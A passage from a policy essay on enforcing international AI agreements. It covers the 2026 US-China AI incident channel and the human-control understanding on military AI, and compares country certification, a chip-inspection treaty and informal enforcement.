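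On 20 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that twelve days earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy the abilities of American models, a charge China called groundless. Even so, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents at their Washington summit that week. China's one-page statement gave few details (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

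The channel was still not working in mid-November, according to VOA, and the two governments relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. Neither has published a way to check whether the other reports everything it should. A government that hid an incident would be hard to catch, for the same reasons that it is hard to prove a company failed to report one. The channel could still be useful for incidents that both sides want to contain, such as an AI system attacking computers in both countries, because neither gains by hiding them.

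Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

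*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work, and compliance would be very hard to monitor. A drone looks the same whether a person or a program picked its target, and an officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is hardly in control. The word "major" also lets each government decide which operations count. In the deterrence condition, D is close to zero, so the size of the penalty barely matters.

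An earlier understanding was narrower and better documented. In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

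Both governments may well keep these promises, since neither gains from a machine starting a war by mistake. But they would be doing so out of self-interest, which offers little reassurance that either would keep a promise it would gain from breaking.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang went beyond intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy in 2025, when they argued that states could deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its projects through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Unlike the usual remedies, sabotage could in principle work within weeks. It could also start a war, and the *Yinhe* affair showed that a state can be confident in its intelligence about a rival and still be wrong.

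### Certifying countries instead of chasing violators

Two kinds of proposal would leave less to a great power's discretion. One is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which suggests an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's laws and regulators met an agreed minimum. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

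The US Federal Aviation Administration already does something similar. It assesses whether another country's aviation regulator meets international safety standards. If the regulator doesn't, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The agency took away Mexico's top rating in May 2021 without having to prove that any particular Mexican airline was unsafe, and restored it in September 2023 after Mexico changed its aviation law.

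Trager and colleagues also propose a way to address the enforcer's lack of will. After a notice period, countries would have to write the trade bans into their own laws to stay certified. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate. Punishing a violator would become the default, and governments would have to organise themselves to avoid it.

Certification therefore mostly raises A. For a medium-sized country with illustrative values of 0.4 for D, 0.4 for A and 0.5 for R, the penalty needed to deter it is 12.5 times its gain. If nearly automatic bans raised A to 0.9, the multiple would fall below 6.

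The plan would still depend on intelligence, because an audit of laws and regulators can miss a project that the government itself is hiding. The plan also does not cover military AI. Customs officers cannot tell by looking at a machine part whether someone designed it with a forbidden model. A ban on cloud services and AI software from uncertified countries would be much easier to enforce than a ban on every product made with AI, though it would hurt those countries less.

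The harder problem is that only countries with large markets can use market access to put pressure on others. The United States could block Mexico's expansion plans with little harm to itself. Few countries could manage without American AI, or Chinese manufactured goods, if they refused them because an auditor had failed the country that made them. The European Union might, if it were willing to accept the losses. An honest auditor might also struggle to assess the United States today. Its main arrangement with leading developers is an accord that six companies have signed. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor would have to decide whether such promises amount to regulation.

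### A treaty with its own inspectors

The draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025 goes much further. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, its central measure is to gather AI chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the chips, and inspectors could rerun declared work to check the declaration. If inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. The draft also provides for caps on chip production and would require chip factories that nobody could track to stop operating.

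Koopmanschap and Barten expect controls of this kind to be technically sufficient for chips inside monitored facilities, but they set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Inspectors can watch a power switch, but they can't stop the host country's army from turning it back on. North Korea, for example, expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and restarted its reactor. Inspectors would still speed up detection, because a government would have to break the rule openly or evict them first, and everyone would know within days.

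To find chips that never entered the system, the draft would rely on outside help, including satellites, human intelligence, protection for whistleblowers and monitoring of where AI researchers work. These are mostly jobs for national governments. The treaty would also need powerful markets, because its members would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out, and stop those countries from renting computing power over the internet. The American rule of November 2026 already attempts part of this.

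| | Informal enforcement | Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges a breach | The enforcing government | An international organisation | Inspectors and treaty members |
| Main penalty | Prosecution, sanctions, loss of supplies | Loss of trade in AI and chips | Shutdown of chips, loss of supplies |
| Needs from intelligence | Nearly all detection | Evidence of hidden and military projects | Locations of undeclared chips |
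| Needs from powerful markets | Leverage over firms and states | Willingness to turn away uncertified countries | Restrictions on countries outside the treaty |
| Obstacle with a great power | Its rivals have little leverage | Others depend on its trade | It can expel the inspectors |

Of the proposals, the draft treaty would give the best warning of a breach by a great power, but the United States and China are least likely to accept it soon. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. Certification requires states to give up less control, and Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start it and let others join.

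### Relying on informal enforcement in the meantime

The best argument for informal enforcement is that its institutions already exist. The United States has prosecutors with chip cases in court, an export licensing office and intelligence services that can be told what to look for. None of these has to wait for a treaty to be ratified. By contrast, Trager and colleagues recommended in 2023 that governments aim to agree on the structure of their proposed regime within six months of a global summit, but there have been several AI summits since and the organisation they proposed still doesn't exist.

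Much of the work of informal enforcement would also carry over to a treaty, which would need chip records, customs officers who know their foreign counterparts, and whistleblowers with somewhere safe to go, no matter who judged breaches. Informal enforcement is strongest against traffickers and companies that depend on American suppliers, so it could keep them from undermining a standard while governments negotiated about the harder cases.

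There is a real risk that governments would treat informal enforcement as good enough and stop negotiating. It might also lapse without much warning, as it did when the United States paused its foreign-bribery cases in 2025. Governments that sign an AI standard could reduce this danger by making breaches a crime under their own laws, so that a Dutch or Japanese prosecutor could bring a case when an American one would not.

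Governments should also start now to record who buys AI chips, before they agree on what the chips may do. They don't need a treaty to require sellers to keep these records.
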